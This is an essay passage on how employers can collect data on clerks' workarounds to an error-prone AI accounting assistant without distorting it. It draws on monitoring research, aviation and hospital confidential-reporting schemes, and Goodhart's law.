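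Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2022) combined results from 94 samples of workers and found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance, although it slightly increased stress. Workers had better attitudes when monitoring was transparent and less invasive. FES (2025) warns that constant surveillance damages trust, motivation and mental health. The law firm Hunton notes that EU regulators, in their 2017 opinion, also identified a chilling effect on confidential communications.

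Monitoring can work when it targets something that employees control. Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee (2015) studied theft-detection software in 392 American restaurants and found that theft by staff fell and revenue rose. Workaround data is different because the clerk controls the export but not the error that prompted it. Under pressure, the clerk can stop exporting, but that won't make the assistant more accurate.

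### Confidential reporting in aviation and health care

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood similar instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were wary of reporting to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the space agency NASA took over as a neutral recipient in 1976. NASA's analysts can phone the person who made a report before they remove names and return the identifying part of the form. The FAA may not use the reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

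People who report a violation within ten days may also avoid a penalty if the FAA learns of it in some other way. But this applies only to inadvertent violations, and a workaround is deliberate by definition. An employer that copied the rule exactly would exclude most of the behaviour it wanted to learn about. It would do better to protect any employee who departs from procedure to get the task right.

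The scheme receives many thousands of reports a year, but NASA warns against using them to estimate how often problems occur, because reporting is voluntary.

Confidentiality alone doesn't guarantee many reports. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. For most of the rest, staff had not thought the event was something to report. Clerks who correct the assistant every day may likewise see the corrections as part of the job.

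A high number of reports can be a good sign. Amy Edmondson found in 1996 that hospital units with better-rated nurse managers had higher recorded rates of medication errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to discuss mistakes. An employer that praises the department with the fewest corrections might be rewarding the one where people are most afraid to report problems.

### How a target destroys the measure

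Suppose a manager learns that clerks exported 1,000 of the assistant's summaries last quarter, thinks this is too many, and removes the export button. Some clerks start retyping the figures into their spreadsheets, and others stop checking them.

| | With the button | Without the button |
|---|---|---|
| Exports recorded | 1,000 | 0 |
| Wrong totals produced by the assistant | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong totals caught after an export | 100 | 0 |
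| Wrong totals caught after retyping | 0 | 60 |
| Wrong totals left in the accounts | 300 | 340 |

In this invented case, the assistant is as unreliable as before, but the problem no longer appears on the dashboard. More errors reach the accounts, and the clerks who still check have to work harder. The employer has also lost the evidence it could have used to estimate the failure rate.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people use it for control. After the English health service told ambulance crews to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, some services' records showed a suspicious cluster of arrivals just inside the limit and very few just outside it (Bevan and Hood, 2006).

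A target for more double-checks would also distort the data. If a manager required every clerk to double-check 20 summaries a week, clerks could open 20 spreadsheets and close them without reading them. Recorded double-checks would rise for sound and faulty summaries alike, so they would be less useful for identifying the faulty ones. A manager who needs a target should base it on the results of a random audit of accepted totals, because clerks can't improve those results by hiding their workarounds.

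### Safeguards and their costs

**Separation from performance review** is the most important protection because it removes the main reason to hide a workaround. A written policy or works agreement can bar managers from using workaround data in appraisals, pay decisions or discipline. This means the employer must sometimes overlook carelessness it could have corrected. The employer also can't promise complete immunity, since a hospital that discovers harm to a patient has to act. The exceptions should be few, such as fraud or deliberate harm, and staff should know them before collection starts. If an employer adds an exception after an embarrassing case, staff will have little reason to trust its later promises.

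The second safeguard is to deny access to individual records, so that managers see only group totals. This makes it harder to interview people about specific changes, and harder for analysts to notice that one cautious clerk accounts for half the flags. As a compromise, an independent team could follow NASA's method by holding names for a few days, asking the clerks why they changed the figures, then deleting the names and passing on only the reasons. The team would cost money, and in a small office even an anonymous reason might reveal who gave it.

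Employers should publish which events they record, who can see the records and how long they keep them. The GDPR already requires much of this. Some people will change their behaviour when they know which actions are counted, which may make old and new figures hard to compare. Secrecy would be worse, because a single leaked report could convince staff that their employer had been spying on them, and they might then do all their checks on paper.

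Finally, users need **feedback on what was fixed**. NASA publishes a monthly bulletin of lessons from its reports. An accounts department could tell clerks that their corrections revealed a problem with credit notes, and when it was fixed. This takes staff time and depends on the provider, which may be slow to act or refuse. Clerks who hear that the assistant has improved may also check it less, so the announcement should name the repaired fault and any known faults that remain, without suggesting that the totals are now safe to accept unread.
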